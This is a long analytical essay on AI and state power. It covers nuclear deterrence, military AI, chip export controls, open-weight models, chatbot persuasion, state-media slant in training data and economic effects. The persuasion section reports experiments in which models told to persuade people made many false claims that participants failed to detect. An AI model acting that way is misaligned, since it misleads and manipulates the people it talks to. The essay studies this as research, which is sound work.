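A nuclear-armed state deters attack as long as it could still retaliate after a surprise strike, so it hides some of its weapons in submarines and on mobile land launchers. Hendrycks and colleagues include a way to locate every nuclear submarine in their list of possible superweapons. They think AI might also pinpoint the mobile launchers and make possible a missile defence good enough to stop any missiles that survived a first strike. A government that could do all this would have little reason to fear retaliation.

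A state that expected a rival's advantage in AI to undermine its deterrent might attack before the technology worked. Hendrycks and colleagues recall that the United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s. They expect sabotage between rivals, which could range from covert cyberattacks to strikes on data centres. They think the threat of sabotage could deter states from seeking such an advantage, and they call this "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction", after the mutual assured destruction of the Cold War.

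The main reply is that a disarming strike has to be almost perfect. Suppose a country has 50 mobile launchers and an attacker has a 95% chance of destroying each one. If the outcomes are independent, the chance of destroying all 50 is about 8%. Even at 99% per launcher, at least one has a 40% chance of surviving, and one could be enough to destroy a city. The attacker cannot rehearse the whole operation, and the defender can respond by moving its launchers more often and building decoys. AI may also help the defender hide. Hendrycks and colleagues themselves list a "fog of war machine" that generates elaborate deceptions.

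Iran's experience gives this reply some support. After more than 13,000 strikes with the most advanced targeting software in use, a much weaker country could still hit back. But Iran had months to recover, while a nuclear first strike would be over in hours. The arithmetic also depends on each launcher surviving or being destroyed independently of the others. A new kind of sensor that exposed every submarine at once would break that assumption, and Hendrycks and colleagues fear this sort of breakthrough. The reply is convincing if AI improves existing search methods, but less so if a superintelligence invents new ones. It also does little to reassure a government that only suspects its rival has made such a breakthrough.

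### Volunteers, companies and ministries

In Ukraine, some of these changes began outside the state. War Room (2025), the online journal of the US Army War College, describes volunteer groups such as Victory Drones that were putting AI on drones and lowering its cost. Volunteers also developed Delta, the military's intelligence system, and labelled much of the combat footage. The government now runs Delta, sets the standards for labelling and has combined the footage in a single military dataset. Breaking Defense (2025) reports that companies can train their models on this dataset only on government computers, and can take away the finished guidance software but not the data. The ministry uses trials to decide which products to recommend for purchase.

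Militias and criminal gangs could acquire and use a module that costs less than $100, builds on public software and takes a day to learn without state support, although they would have the same difficulty as a peacetime army in keeping it up to date.

In the United States, the state acted first when the Pentagon founded Maven. In March 2026 the deputy secretary, Steve Feinberg, ordered that the software become a permanent programme with its own budget line. Maven had about 50,000 users in January and more than 100,000 by September. *Maven is becoming the Pentagon’s everything app* (Croxton, 2026) quotes the Pentagon's AI chief as saying that it had by then replaced "six, eight, ten" older systems. Soldiers and officials decided what to strike and when.

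But the Pentagon has brought less of the technology in-house than Ukraine's government has. Palantir supplies the platform, and Anthropic supplied the language model, which the Pentagon kept using in Iran after a dispute with the company over the terms of use. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, said the department had relied on a single AI vendor and could not easily switch, because fitting each new model into classified systems takes a lot of work.

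## Chips, export controls and foreign models since 2022

The Pentagon's AI suppliers are American, but most other governments buy chips from abroad and rent the best models from foreign companies, whose home governments can order them to stop selling. This is distributive power in Mann's sense, because one state gains leverage as another loses freedom of action. The United States has used this leverage against China since October 2022. China is now drafting its own controls, and America's allies have found that they can lose access too.

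### From a chip design to a data centre

Nvidia, the leading AI chip company, designs its processors in the United States but does not make them. According to Republic World's *Nvidia Stops Shipping US-Approved H200 AI Chips To China*, TSMC, the world's largest contract chipmaker, makes Nvidia's H200, a chip for training and running large models, in Taiwan. TSMC prints the circuits onto silicon discs with machines that very few firms can build, and the Dutch company ASML dominates the market for those that print the finest patterns. Other plants package the processor with high-bandwidth memory, stacks of memory chips that supply data fast enough to keep the processor from sitting idle. Two South Korean companies and one American company make most of this memory. Server makers then assemble the chips into racks. Data-centre operators supply the building, power and cooling, and often rent out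 computing time.

Dozens of countries have land and electricity, so no government can stop another from building a data centre by withholding either. But a newcomer to advanced chipmaking, memory or lithography needs years of practice and a great deal of money, and a customer who loses one of these suppliers may have no other. The governments of the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, South Korea and Japan therefore matter most.

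The United States claims jurisdiction over many goods that foreign factories make with American technology. Covington's *US Department of Commerce Strengthens Export Controls on Advanced Computing* (2024) describes a December 2024 rule that extended this claim to more foreign-made items. A factory in Taiwan may therefore need American permission to ship a chip that never passes through the United States. The claim is effective because the factory needs American machines, software and customers.

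### When a good becomes strategic

Governments call many goods strategic without saying what they mean. Ding and Dafoe (2021), in *The Logic of Strategic Assets*, offer a formula:

strategic level = importance × externality × nationalization

Importance is the good's economic or military usefulness. An externality is a cost or benefit to the country that companies and individual armed services ignore in their decisions. Nationalization is the degree to which that cost or benefit falls on one nation and not on its rivals. The formula multiplies the three factors, so a good that scores zero on any of them is not strategic. For example, infantry platoons need machine guns, but most countries can easily make or buy them, so machine guns don't require attention from the top of government.

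Nitrate in the First World War scored highly on all three. Germany needed it for explosives, and almost 80% of the world's supply came from Chile. A German firm buying Chilean nitrate had little reason to pay for protection against a blockade that would harm the whole country, so there was an externality. The harm was also one-sided, because the British navy could stop shipments to Germany without stopping Britain's own. The blockade severely hampered German explosives production, but Ding and Dafoe note that Germany might have lost much earlier if its industry had not learned to make synthetic nitrogen. A cut-off does the most damage before the target finds a substitute, and it also gives the target a strong reason to look for one.

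Ding and Dafoe describe two other kinds of externality. In some industries, such as aircraft engines, high barriers to entry protect whoever is ahead. Others, such as railways, bring benefits to the whole economy that no single investor can capture. Chips involve both, as well as the risk of a cut-off, and a policy that suits one of these problems may be wrong for another. When they wrote, American firms had around half of the world market for chipmaking equipment. If Washington bars these firms from selling to China, it exploits China's dependence, but the firms lose revenue that could have paid for their next generation of machines. European and Japanese competitors may also take the orders unless their governments impose the same ban.

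A control can also be too broad. In 1986 the US government declared the whole machine-tool industry strategic and negotiated limits on imports from Japan and other countries. The limits held back new suppliers in Belgium, Denmark, Italy and Spain, which had been reducing US dependence on Japan. Ding and Dafoe also think dependence gets too much attention in discussions of AI. They see AI as strategic mainly because its benefits spread through the whole economy, and export controls do nothing to increase that spread at home.

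### The controls of October 2022

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US Commerce Department office that runs export controls, issued rules on 7 October 2022 that it describes as restricting China's ability to buy or make advanced computing chips. BIS reinforced the rules a year later, and in December 2024 it added controls on high-bandwidth memory and more chipmaking equipment.

Chips below the performance limits remained legal, so Nvidia designed one, the H20, for the Chinese market. Renting chips abroad was another way around the rules. According to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026), Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became some of the largest importers of advanced AI chips, partly because data centres there sold computing time to Chinese companies. The 2023 rules barred exports to third countries "for an entity" based in China. BIS now says this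 covered chips that stayed in Malaysia but were used by a customer in Shanghai, although the rules did not expressly address that case.

In Hindustan Times' *China plays long game on US chip retaliation after Nvidia whiplash*, the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, forecasts that by the end of 2027 nearly a third of China's advanced compute will come from rented data centres abroad and another 7% from smuggled chips. The forecast predates the latest American rules.

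The controls still seem to have limited the size of Chinese training runs. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026), citing the research group Epoch AI, puts the largest at about 2 × 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, and says that by 20 October 2026 no released Chinese model had reached 10²⁶. The scarcity of chips also encouraged Chinese developers to use less computation, for instance with "mixture of experts" models, which use only part of the network for each query. The best Chinese models are only months behind the American ones. The controls may have kept China from catching up, but nobody can observe what Chinese companies would have built with unlimited chips.

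### The diffusion rule and the promotion of exports

In January 2025, in its last days in office, the Biden administration published the AI Diffusion Rule. According to *Controls In The Cloud* (2026), a summary by the law firm Holland & Knight, the rule required a licence to export advanced chips to any country, with some exceptions, and controlled the weights of the most advanced models. It also sorted countries into tiers. Close allies could buy chips with few restrictions, countries such as China were shut out, and most others faced limits on how many they could buy.

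The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule and formally rescinded it in November 2026. The rule therefore had little direct effect. Its withdrawal mattered more because nothing replaced it for eighteen months, and the rental business continued to supply Chinese customers.

Washington meanwhile began to promote exports that the rule would have limited. In July 2025 President Trump signed an executive order telling the Commerce Department to support exports of complete packages of American chips, models and applications. The order left the controls on China in force. The administration expected countries that build their public services and industries on American technology to keep buying it and to have less use for China's. It is hard to say how many sales the order produced, because foreign demand for American chips was already strong.

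The policy also requires buyers to trust that supply will continue, and in June 2026 Washington damaged that trust. *How Middle Powers Can Survive the AI Race* (Winter-Levy et al., 2026), a Carnegie Endowment paper, recounts the episode. Anthropic had announced plans to extend access to Mythos, its most advanced model, to governments and institutions in fifteen partner countries. Less than two weeks later, the US government told the company to cut off all foreign access to Mythos and to Fable, a more limited public version. It also barred OpenAI from releasing GPT-5.6 to the public. It later lifted both restrictions, but allied governments had learned that they could lose a model they relied on without doing anything to provoke it.

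Hindustan Times' *America's AI labs are under threat from cheap Chinese rivals* reports that this unpredictability encouraged the adoption of Chinese models. On OpenRouter, a marketplace where developers buy access to many models, customers used models from the top American and Chinese labs about equally in May 2026. In June, use of the American models rose by two-thirds, while use of the Chinese models tripled. The Chinese models were also much cheaper, so it is unclear how much of the difference the cut-off explains. OpenRouter's customers are not typical of all users.

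### Selling chips to China, and then not selling them

Policy on direct sales to China changed direction several times. In April 2025 the Trump administration stopped exports of Nvidia's H20 chip, and three months later it assured the company that exports could resume (Becher 2025, *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China*). In December Trump promised to allow sales of the more powerful H200 to approved Chinese customers.

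Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026) lists the conditions for H200 sales to China, which were published in January 2026. Shipments to China and Macau could not exceed half the quantity sold to American customers for domestic use. A laboratory in the United States had to test the chips, which then incurred a 25% tariff as they passed through the country. Washington approved ten Chinese buyers, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance, but continued to withhold Nvidia's newer Blackwell and Rubin chips. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs BIS, said the sales would strengthen the "American technology ecosystem".

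Beijing then restricted imports because it wanted Chinese companies to use domestic processors. In July, Kessler told Congress that very few H200s had reached mainland China or Hong Kong (Quaggin, 2026, *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals*). Sales of the H200 and related chips then rose to $2.4 billion in the quarter that ended on 25 October. By November, according to Reuters, several large Chinese internet companies had obtained about 10,000 H200s each, while some 600,000 were in Hong Kong pending permission to enter the mainland. These figures are hard to reconcile, since $2.4 billion for 600,000 chips is only $4,000 each, far below the price of an H200. Perhaps Nvidia had not yet counted most of the chips in Hong Kong as sales.

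On 17 November Nvidia said that it had stopped shipping these chips to China, without explaining why. China's government had turned away hardware that its own companies wanted, accepting that their work would be slower for now so that China would depend less on foreign hardware later. It could do this partly because those companies could still rent better chips elsewhere.

The day before Nvidia's announcement, the Commerce Department released a rule to restrict Chinese companies' rental of computing power abroad. BIS (2026) says the rule will stop them from using data centres in third countries to get around controls on physical shipments. Suppliers now need a licence to ship chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if they know it will provide more than a set amount of computing power to a company based in China or another restricted country. The threshold equals about 750 of Nvidia's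 H100 or H200 chips, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). Shipments to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand, Brazil and the United Arab Emirates also need licences. In the first five countries, companies with American headquarters are exempt if they report monthly, according to Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026). The rule thus gives American cloud companies an advantage over local ones.

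A Chinese company can still rent less than the threshold, and systems that recommend products or videos are exempt. Enforcement depends on data-centre operators finding out who ultimately owns their customers. Operators that already serve Chinese companies have 90 days to obtain a licence, so the rule's effect will not be clear before 2027.

China threatened countermeasures but has so far held back. In late November it extended a pause on its restrictions on exporting gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States. Manufacturers need these materials for chips and military equipment. China could end the pause if American enforcement hurts it.

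### China's draft controls of October 2026

On 16 October 2026 Chinese ministries proposed restricting or banning exports of 40 technologies, 23 of them in AI. The proposal would ban exports of the core technology of models trained on sensitive national data, and of agents built for settings such as national defence, according to Boston 25 News' *China moves to curb tech exports, including AI, citing national security risks*. According to ChinaTalk, other advanced models would need an export licence if they crossed any of three thresholds: 10²⁶ operations in training, 2 trillion parameters (the numbers that make up a model's weights), or a place in the world's top ten on measures such as performance or usage.

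The parameter threshold currently matters most, because four recent Chinese models exceed it, including Kimi K3 from the Beijing company Moonshot AI, while none has reached the training threshold. The top-ten test could cover many more models, because the draft does not specify whose ranking applies.

China's proposed export controls on AI would still let foreign customers use Chinese models through websites, apps and connections to their own software, as RTTNews' *China Proposes Export Controls On 23 AI Technologies Amid U.S. Tech Rivalry* (2026) reports. The controls would not apply to technology already in the public domain, and open-source exports would get simplified licensing. But installing a covered model on foreign servers or selling its developer to a foreign owner would count as an export. Chinese regulators had already forced Meta to undo its purchase of Manus, a Chinese start-up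 that had moved to Singapore.

The proposals are still a draft, but exporters of the listed technologies have had to register in advance since the day of the announcement. ChinaTalk suggests that companies may hurry to publish large models before the rules are final. Moonshot released the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November, less than three weeks after the announcement, so the registration requirement had evidently not stopped open publication. This one release does not show that the company was hurrying.

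### How far open-weight models trail

The standard way to measure how far an open-weight model trails closed models is to find when a closed model first reached its score on a collection of tests. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, did this with an index from the testing company Artificial Analysis. On 3 December 2026 Kimi K3.1 Pro, the best open-weight model from any country, scored 337. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that score 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, scored 323 and was 177 days behind. The leading model, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368.

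The lag grows by a day every day until someone publishes a better open model. Kimi K3.1 Pro was only 64 days behind when its weights were released. Epoch AI (2026), using a different index, finds an average lag of four months since January. Both estimates compare only models that the public can use. Companies may have reached the same scores earlier with unreleased models, so open-weight models could be further behind the best models in existence.

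A state that the United States refuses to supply can still download Kimi K3.1 Pro and keep it. A three-month delay hardly matters to a tax office or a hospital, which will probably take longer than that to reorganise its work around any model. The delay matters more to a government whose opponents have the newest system, especially in cybersecurity, where the delay is longer.

Hardware is a bigger obstacle. Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*, reporting on a study by the non-profit Mozilla, says that Kimi K3 takes up about 1.56 terabytes and that the recommended set-up needs at least 64 AI chips. An open model small enough for one server scored 10 points below the leading model, and one that fitted on a single chip scored 23 points below. The usual estimates of a lag of a few months therefore apply to a country that can obtain dozens of good chips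 for each copy of the model, or rent them from a cloud company. A government without access to such chips is much further behind, even if it can download the same models.

Governments also cannot count on getting future versions, because Moonshot may stop publishing its weights and Beijing may refuse a licence. A government that does not trust Chinese models can use Ergo and accept three more months of delay, but Amazon could also keep its next model closed. Open weights still weaken American threats to cut countries off. When a rival offers a model that is almost as good, the United States loses more customers and influence with each cutoff and gains less leverage.

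### What middle powers can do

Most states cannot build frontier models or dominate the chip industry. Winter-Levy and his colleagues think such a state's best strategy depends on how fast the frontier advances and on what they call the "frontier premium", meaning how far the best systems are ahead of open models and other cheap substitutes. This gives four scenarios:

| | Small gap | Large gap |
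|---|---|---|
| Slower progress | Adopt for Advantage | Tiered Access |
| Faster progress | Transform or Die | Chokepoint World |

In a Chokepoint World, one company or a small group builds systems that others can't easily copy. Huge amounts of compute bring large gains, developers learn to prevent distillation, and the United States keeps its lead in chips. The US government then has the means and a motive to restrict the best models, and lets only some allies use them. Winter-Levy advises some middle powers to hold something the United States needs, ideally a position in the supply chain for advanced AI.

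If the gap is large but progress is slower, terms of access still matter a great deal, and a state has more time to negotiate them. If the gap is small, withholding a model achieves little, and the benefits go to countries whose firms and offices put AI to use, much as Ding argues. Countries that adapt slowly are in more danger when progress is also fast. The world at the end of 2026 is closest to "Transform or Die", judging by the open-weight lag. The cut-off in June looked more like a Chokepoint World, and if companies hold much stronger models in private, the gap may already be larger than it appears.

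Winter-Levy and his colleagues think leverage in the supply chain is valuable in almost every scenario. The Netherlands has it through ASML, and South Korea through memory chips. But most countries have nothing comparable, and acquiring it takes decades. Taiwan, for example, was already investing in semiconductors in the early 1980s. Using this leverage also puts it at risk, because a government that blocks its own leading exporter gives customers a reason to find or build a replacement.

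Britain has tried to build some computing capacity. Its Isambard-AI supercomputer in Bristol, which opened fully in 2025, cost £225 million and contains 5,448 Nvidia processors. If all of them were available and performed like the chips in Mozilla's set-up, they could run about 85 copies of Kimi K3. Researchers can therefore use an advanced model in Britain under British rules, and no foreign company can close their account. Britain supplied the site, electricity and staff, but it bought the system from an American company, Hewlett Packard Enterprise, and imported the processors, which Nvidia, also American, designed and a Taiwanese company manufactured. When the chips become uncompetitive, probably within a few years, Britain will have to buy replacements from much the same suppliers.

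## Chatbots, persuasion and official ideology since 2022

Running Kimi K3 on a British supercomputer would protect researchers from having their access cut off from abroad, but not from whatever the model had learned about Taiwan during its development in Beijing. Governments have worried about this kind of influence since OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. It is an example of what Mann calls ideological power, which he divides into two forms.

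An ideology is "transcendent" when it crosses borders and joins people who otherwise have little in common. Mann's example is medieval Christendom, whose shared norms kept some peace among people under many rulers. He thinks modern Europe could not have arisen without it. Ideology as "immanent morale" strengthens a group that already exists. Marches and street fights did this for fascist paramilitaries between the world wars.

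Both forms need a network or organisation to carry them. According to Schroeder, Mann accepts that revolutionary ideas raised morale within France after 1789 but doubts that they had much effect outside it. The available networks could not carry them far, and France lost the war in 1815.

More than a billion people now use AI, mostly models from a few companies. A company can change overnight how its model answers questions about Taiwan for users in a hundred countries. But each user talks to the model alone, without knowing the other users or owing them anything. If Mann is right, chatbots should be better at spreading ideas across borders than at binding people into a group, unless an existing party or army uses them on its own members.

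### What the persuasion experiments found

Much of the evidence on whether chatbots change minds comes from researchers at Oxford and the UK government's AI Security Institute. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had 19 models argue with British adults about 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100 before and after chatting with a model instructed to persuade them. The chats lasted nine minutes on average.

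In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) tested models against skilled people, including four world champion debaters and professional fundraisers. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) measured whether people signed a real petition with their name and email address.

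Lin and colleagues, a separate team, studied elections. Two months before the 2024 US election, they had Americans chat with a model biased towards Kamala Harris or Donald Trump, according to the health news site The Doctor Will See You Now. They ran similar experiments in Canada and Poland, and PsyPost's *AI can change political opinions by flooding voters* describes a follow-up some weeks later.

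| Experiment | Participants | Immediate effect | Effect later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hackenburg and colleagues on 707 issues | 76,977 | 8.6 to 11.8 points for four leading models | 36 to 42% of one model's effect after a month |
| Hackenburg and colleagues on expert persuaders | 6,923 | 12.9 points for AI, 7.3 for humans | 1.9 and 0.4 points after 5 to 10 months |
| Hackenburg and colleagues on petitions | 14,779 | 12.8 and 19.7 percentage points more signatures in two studies | – |
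| Lin and colleagues, United States | More than 2,300 | 3.9 points towards Harris among likely Trump voters; 1.5 towards Trump among Harris voters | About a third after some weeks |
| Lin and colleagues, Canada and Poland | 3,648 | About 10 points | – |

Models persuaded mainly by making many factual claims. In the 2025 experiments, telling a model to use facts and evidence raised its effect from 8.3 to 10.6 points, while giving it personal information about the participant added less than half a point on average. *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) also found that customised messages were not clearly more persuasive than a generic one. It found no clear gain from conversation either, but Hackenburg and colleagues found a chat with GPT-4o 41% more persuasive than a 200-word message.

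The contest with the debaters also suggests that the AI's advantage was speed rather than eloquence. A typical AI reply was 294 words long and arrived in under a second, while the debaters took 95 seconds to write 54 words. Even after the debaters had spent hours practising against the AI, it beat them by 4.1 points. When the researchers made it write at human speed and length, it made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37, and its advantage disappeared.

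Many of the claims were false. For one version of GPT-4o, 62% of claims were accurate when it was told to use information, and 78% otherwise. *AI chatbots can persuade voters* (Vargiu and Nai, 2025), a commentary on the experiments, notes that accuracy was especially poor when chatbots supported right-wing positions. The models' persuasiveness doesn't seem to have come from lying, because telling them to fabricate information did not increase it. But participants were bad at noticing false claims, and their sense that their conversation partner had made things up had almost no correlation with the share of claims that were false.

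A government doesn't need the largest model to do this. Hackenburg and colleagues trained a version of GPT-4o to predict which of at least 12 possible replies would be most persuasive, then used it to choose the replies of a small open-weight model. The small model's persuasive effect rose from about 6 points to 9, matching an unmodified GPT-4o. Training with ten times more computation added only 1.6 points. Chip controls therefore look like a poor way to keep persuasive AI from a hostile state.

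In the petition experiments, the models and prompts that changed attitudes most were not the ones that produced the most signatures. Attitudes changed mainly among people who had not supported the cause, while the extra signatures came mainly from people who already did. Getting existing supporters to act is a little like strengthening what Mann calls morale, and a party could use this effect to rouse its sympathisers. But people who sign a petition alone at a screen do not become members of a group by doing so.

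### From a paid survey to politics

Researchers paid the participants to start these conversations. Participants in the 2025 experiments could leave after two exchanges but stayed for seven on average, so they were probably interested. A campaign, however, must first get people to open the chat. *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (2025) puts the cost of AI persuasion at $48 to $74 per persuaded voter, including the cost of reaching people, compared with $100 for ordinary campaigning. The saving depends on finding enough people willing to chat, and for this reason the paper concludes that chatbots were probably not yet a substantial threat to democracy.

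Voters also hear from the other side, whereas in the experiments one advocate had the participant's attention for several minutes and no opponent replied. If rival campaigns use equally good models, their effects may largely cancel out. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that the companies supplying the models would then have the advantage, because they decide which positions a model will argue for.

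The size of the effect also depends on the subject. Many of the British experiments concerned policies on which people may have had no firm view. American voters, who knew both presidential candidates well, changed their views much less. Loyalty to a nation or a regime is probably even harder to change in ten minutes. Nature Asia (2025) adds that participants in the election experiments knew the AI would try to persuade them. This could have made them more wary, although in other research, labelling a message as AI-generated has not made it less persuasive.

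The biggest difference may be that these models were instructed to persuade. Most people who ask a chatbot about politics choose their own questions, and nobody has told the model to change their minds. Any influence then comes from the model's ordinary slant, which is usually milder than deliberate persuasion but present in every answer.

### Slant in the models and in their training data

Buyl, Rogiers and colleagues measured this slant indirectly in *Large language models reflect the ideology of their creators* (2026). They asked 19 models to describe 3,991 political figures in up to six languages, then, in a new conversation, asked each model how favourable its description was. They avoided political questionnaires because a model's answers to them can change with the wording.

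The main difference ran from progressive pluralism to conservative nationalism and accounted for 55% of the variation. Western models described advocates of human rights, equality and minorities relatively favorably. Two models built for Arabic speakers, Jais and Silma, were at the nationalist end. Models answering in Chinese were especially negative about people known for opposing the Chinese state. But American models also differed from one another on progressive values, so a model's country of origin doesn't determine its slant. The comparison cannot separate the effects of developers' intentions from those of the training text in each language.

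Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *State media control influences large language models*, show how a government can influence models it does not regulate. They searched a public training dataset for documents that shared long passages with about 730,000 Chinese articles that the state had scripted or selected. More than 3.1 million Chinese-language documents matched, which was only 1.64% of the total but about 41 times the number from Chinese Wikipedia. Among documents that mentioned political leaders or institutions, the share reached 24%. Only 12% of the matches came from known government or news sites, so excluding those sites would leave most of the text in the training data.

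They then further trained Llama 2, an open-weight American model whose original training data included little Chinese. After training on 6,400 scripted articles, its answers in Chinese were more favourable to the Chinese government than the original model's almost 80% of the time. Unscripted articles on similar topics from state-controlled media had a weaker effect. This comparison matters because Chinese writing in general might be more favourable to China than English writing is, even when the state hasn't scripted it.

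Commercial models' answers differ by language as expected. Waight and colleagues report that nine human judges found the Chinese answer more favourable to China than the English one in 75% of comparisons. They also studied 37 countries whose main language is mostly spoken within their borders. The less free a country's press, the more favourable the models' answers about its government were in that language than in English. Solomon Messing, a co-author, repeated this with 2026 models across 38 countries and found a correlation of −0.89 between press freedom and this difference. The correlation could have other causes, but the training experiment makes state media a plausible explanation.

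Mann's rule about carriers fits this case well. The Chinese Publicity Department's words reach a user in Toronto through newspapers, websites that copy them, a company that collects web pages and an American developer. None of these carriers has to agree with the words, and no one has to intend for them to reach that user.

Independent publishers have unintentionally made the problem worse. Li, Haider and colleagues (2026), in *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries*, extracted 118 million state-media articles from web data that developers use for training. State media made up well under 1% of the English pages, but the share of it from outlets under government editorial control rose from 39% in 2013 to 93% in 2025. The most recent jump came mainly because independent public broadcasters had blocked the software that collects pages. These figures use the 2025 labels, which classify American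 government broadcasters such as Voice of America as controlled. Under the 2022 labels, the share rose from 33% to 82%.

Small languages are more exposed, with state media of all kinds supplying 17.8% of the Uyghur web text and 7.8% of the Belarusian. Li and colleagues also tested models that look up articles before answering. On questions about 251 disputed territories, a country's state media shifted answers towards that country's claims, most strongly when the articles were in English and aimed at foreigners. The tests used older models such as GPT-4o, and newer ones may be less influenced by such sources.

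### Content rules, procurement and national models

China controls chatbots' answers directly. Its interim measures on generative AI, in force since August 2023, require models to uphold "core socialist values" and forbid content that harms the nation's image or undermines national unity. A company must pass a security assessment and register its algorithm before releasing a service that could shape public opinion. According to *Political censorship in large language models originating from China* (Pan and Xu, 2026), 238 services completed the process in 2024. The internet regulator also audits models, and in mid-2025 it had companies strengthen their filters for politically sensitive content.

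Pan and Xu asked four Chinese and five American models 145 questions about Chinese politics, 100 times each. When asked in Chinese, the Chinese models refused to answer between 10% and 60% of the time, and DeepSeek refused about 36% of the time. No American model refused more than 3% of the time. Some answers were false, including one that described Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned Nobel Peace Prize laureate, as a Japanese scientist. DeepSeek also declined to give travel advice about one section of the Great Wall, possibly because of nearby rock inscriptions praising Mao.

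These refusals are probably due in large part to the rules. The gap between Chinese and American models was much smaller on less sensitive questions, and a model's country of origin mattered more than the language of the question. ChatGLM, the Chinese model that refused least, was a version from before the rules took effect, but it also had academic origins, and Pan and Xu do not claim to have proved the cause. Foreign companies that build products on Chinese models may pass on the censorship without knowing it. If they notice it, they can retrain an open-weight model to remove it.

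The United States has no such approval process. In July 2025 President Trump signed an executive order, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, which told agencies to buy only language models that meet two principles, "truth-seeking" and "ideological neutrality". It singles out diversity, equity and inclusion as a dogma to avoid. Suppliers that break the terms may have to pay for the removal of their models. The order covers only the government's own purchases, but a company that would rather not maintain two versions of a model has a reason to change the one everybody uses. Buyl and colleagues doubt that a neutral model is possible. If they are right, the order gives influence to the officials who decide what counts as neutral.

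Other governments and companies have backed models in their own languages. A German consortium designed Teuken to reflect European values better than English-centred models do, the Emirati company G42 developed Jais, and Russia's Sberbank developed GigaChat. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026) describes a model for languages that larger models serve poorly. Its developers filtered Russian state propaganda out of the training data. The paper cites an audit in which ten leading chatbots repeated a Russian network's false stories in about a third of their answers.

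A national model influences only the people who choose to use it. China limited that choice by blocking ChatGPT in February 2023, so its content rules cover most of the chatbots its citizens can easily reach. A democracy that funds a model in its own language has to compete with ChatGPT for users.

### Two readings of AI as an ideological force

*Large AI models are cultural and social technologies* (Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues, 2025) argues that people should stop thinking of large models as intelligent agents and compare them instead to print, markets and bureaucracies. A price condenses what millions of buyers and sellers know into one number and loses most of the detail, and a language model does something similar with the writing of millions of people. The paper predicts large effects, like those of print and bureaucracy, and asks whether models will make culture more uniform or help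 people combine different perspectives. It also points out that people had to work hard to create the editors, libel law and election law that restrained earlier technologies.

This reading explains the state-media findings well. If a model summarises what people have written, then a government that pays for much of the writing will influence the summary. It explains the debating experiments less well, because a short instruction made the same model argue for whichever side the researchers chose. Used this way, a model resembles a newspaper with a proprietor more than it does a market. Farrell and his co-authors worry about concentrated ownership, but mainly because owners could keep the economic gains.

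Asmolov (2026), in *How authoritarian ideas about AI governance shape global debates*, examines ideas about AI rather than ideas that AI spreads. He identifies three Russian narratives: that AI is a tool of global domination, that "Western AI" threatens other cultures, and that AI makes the state efficient. He argues that as these narratives circulate, they encourage other governments, including democratic ones, to treat AI as a matter of sovereignty and security. He compares this to "reflexive control", a Soviet strategic concept of influencing others by shaping how they perceive their situation.

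The warning that "AI sovereignty" can serve as an excuse for censorship is fair, but democracies may well want it for reasons other than Russian influence. *Technology as Statecraft* (Hu, Zhang and Galligan 2025) describes case studies of the United States, France, Brazil and Singapore in which states invested more in AI where their elites perceived stronger foreign rivalry. Washington's cut-off in June 2026 also gave allied governments a practical reason to want their own models, independent of any Russian argument. Asmolov presents his contribution as mainly theoretical. Testing it would require tracing particular Russian arguments into other governments' policy documents, much as Waight and colleagues traced scripted sentences into training data.

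### Legitimacy at home and influence abroad

So far, no direct evidence shows that AI has changed any state's legitimacy among its citizens or its influence abroad. Chinese models have gained many foreign users, but some of them may use the models only for tasks such as fixing software and never ask about political topics such as Taiwan.

Researchers have tested parts of the process separately. State-scripted text makes a model's answers more favourable to that state, and a persuasive conversation can still have a small effect on opinion months later. Li and colleagues cite research on state media rather than chatbots. Experimental evidence indicates that it can influence how legitimate and competent a government seems to foreigners, and other research links exposure to it at home with less protest.

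Nobody appears to have followed the same people through the whole process. Bilingual Chinese speakers living outside China would be a good group to study, because the same chatbot describes the Chinese government more favourably to them in one language than in the other. Researchers could randomly assign them to use it in Chinese or English for several months, and ask their opinion of the government before and after.

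## Output, jobs and tax revenue since 2023

Statisticians have measured output, wages and taxes for decades, so if AI is changing economic power at home, their figures should eventually show it. A state gains when people produce more and it can tax part of the increase, but output can rise without raising tax revenue.

If an accountancy firm's staff start using a chatbot, the firm's own government could collect more tax or less, depending on how they use it and who benefits. If they only use it to tidy up emails, output hardly changes. If it halves the time needed to prepare each tax return but a partner still has to check every one, the firm may finish no more returns than before. If the firm does finish more, competition may force it to cut its fees, in which case customers benefit and neither wages nor profits rise. If it keeps its fees and employs fewer people, income moves from staff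 to partners. If the software company charges enough to capture most of the saving, the income moves to wherever that company books its profits.

### Who uses AI

In the first quarter of 2026 the share of the world's working-age people using generative AI rose from 16.3% to 17.8%, according to Microsoft's *The state of global AI diffusion in 2026* (2026). The United Arab Emirates led with 70.1%. The United States, whose companies make the best models, came 21st with 31.3%. Our World in Data's *Estimated share of working-age adults who use generative AI* (2026) explains that Microsoft scales up anonymised data from its own platforms, which cover Russia, Iran and parts of China poorly. The measure also counts people who tried a chatbot during the period the same as people who work with one all day.

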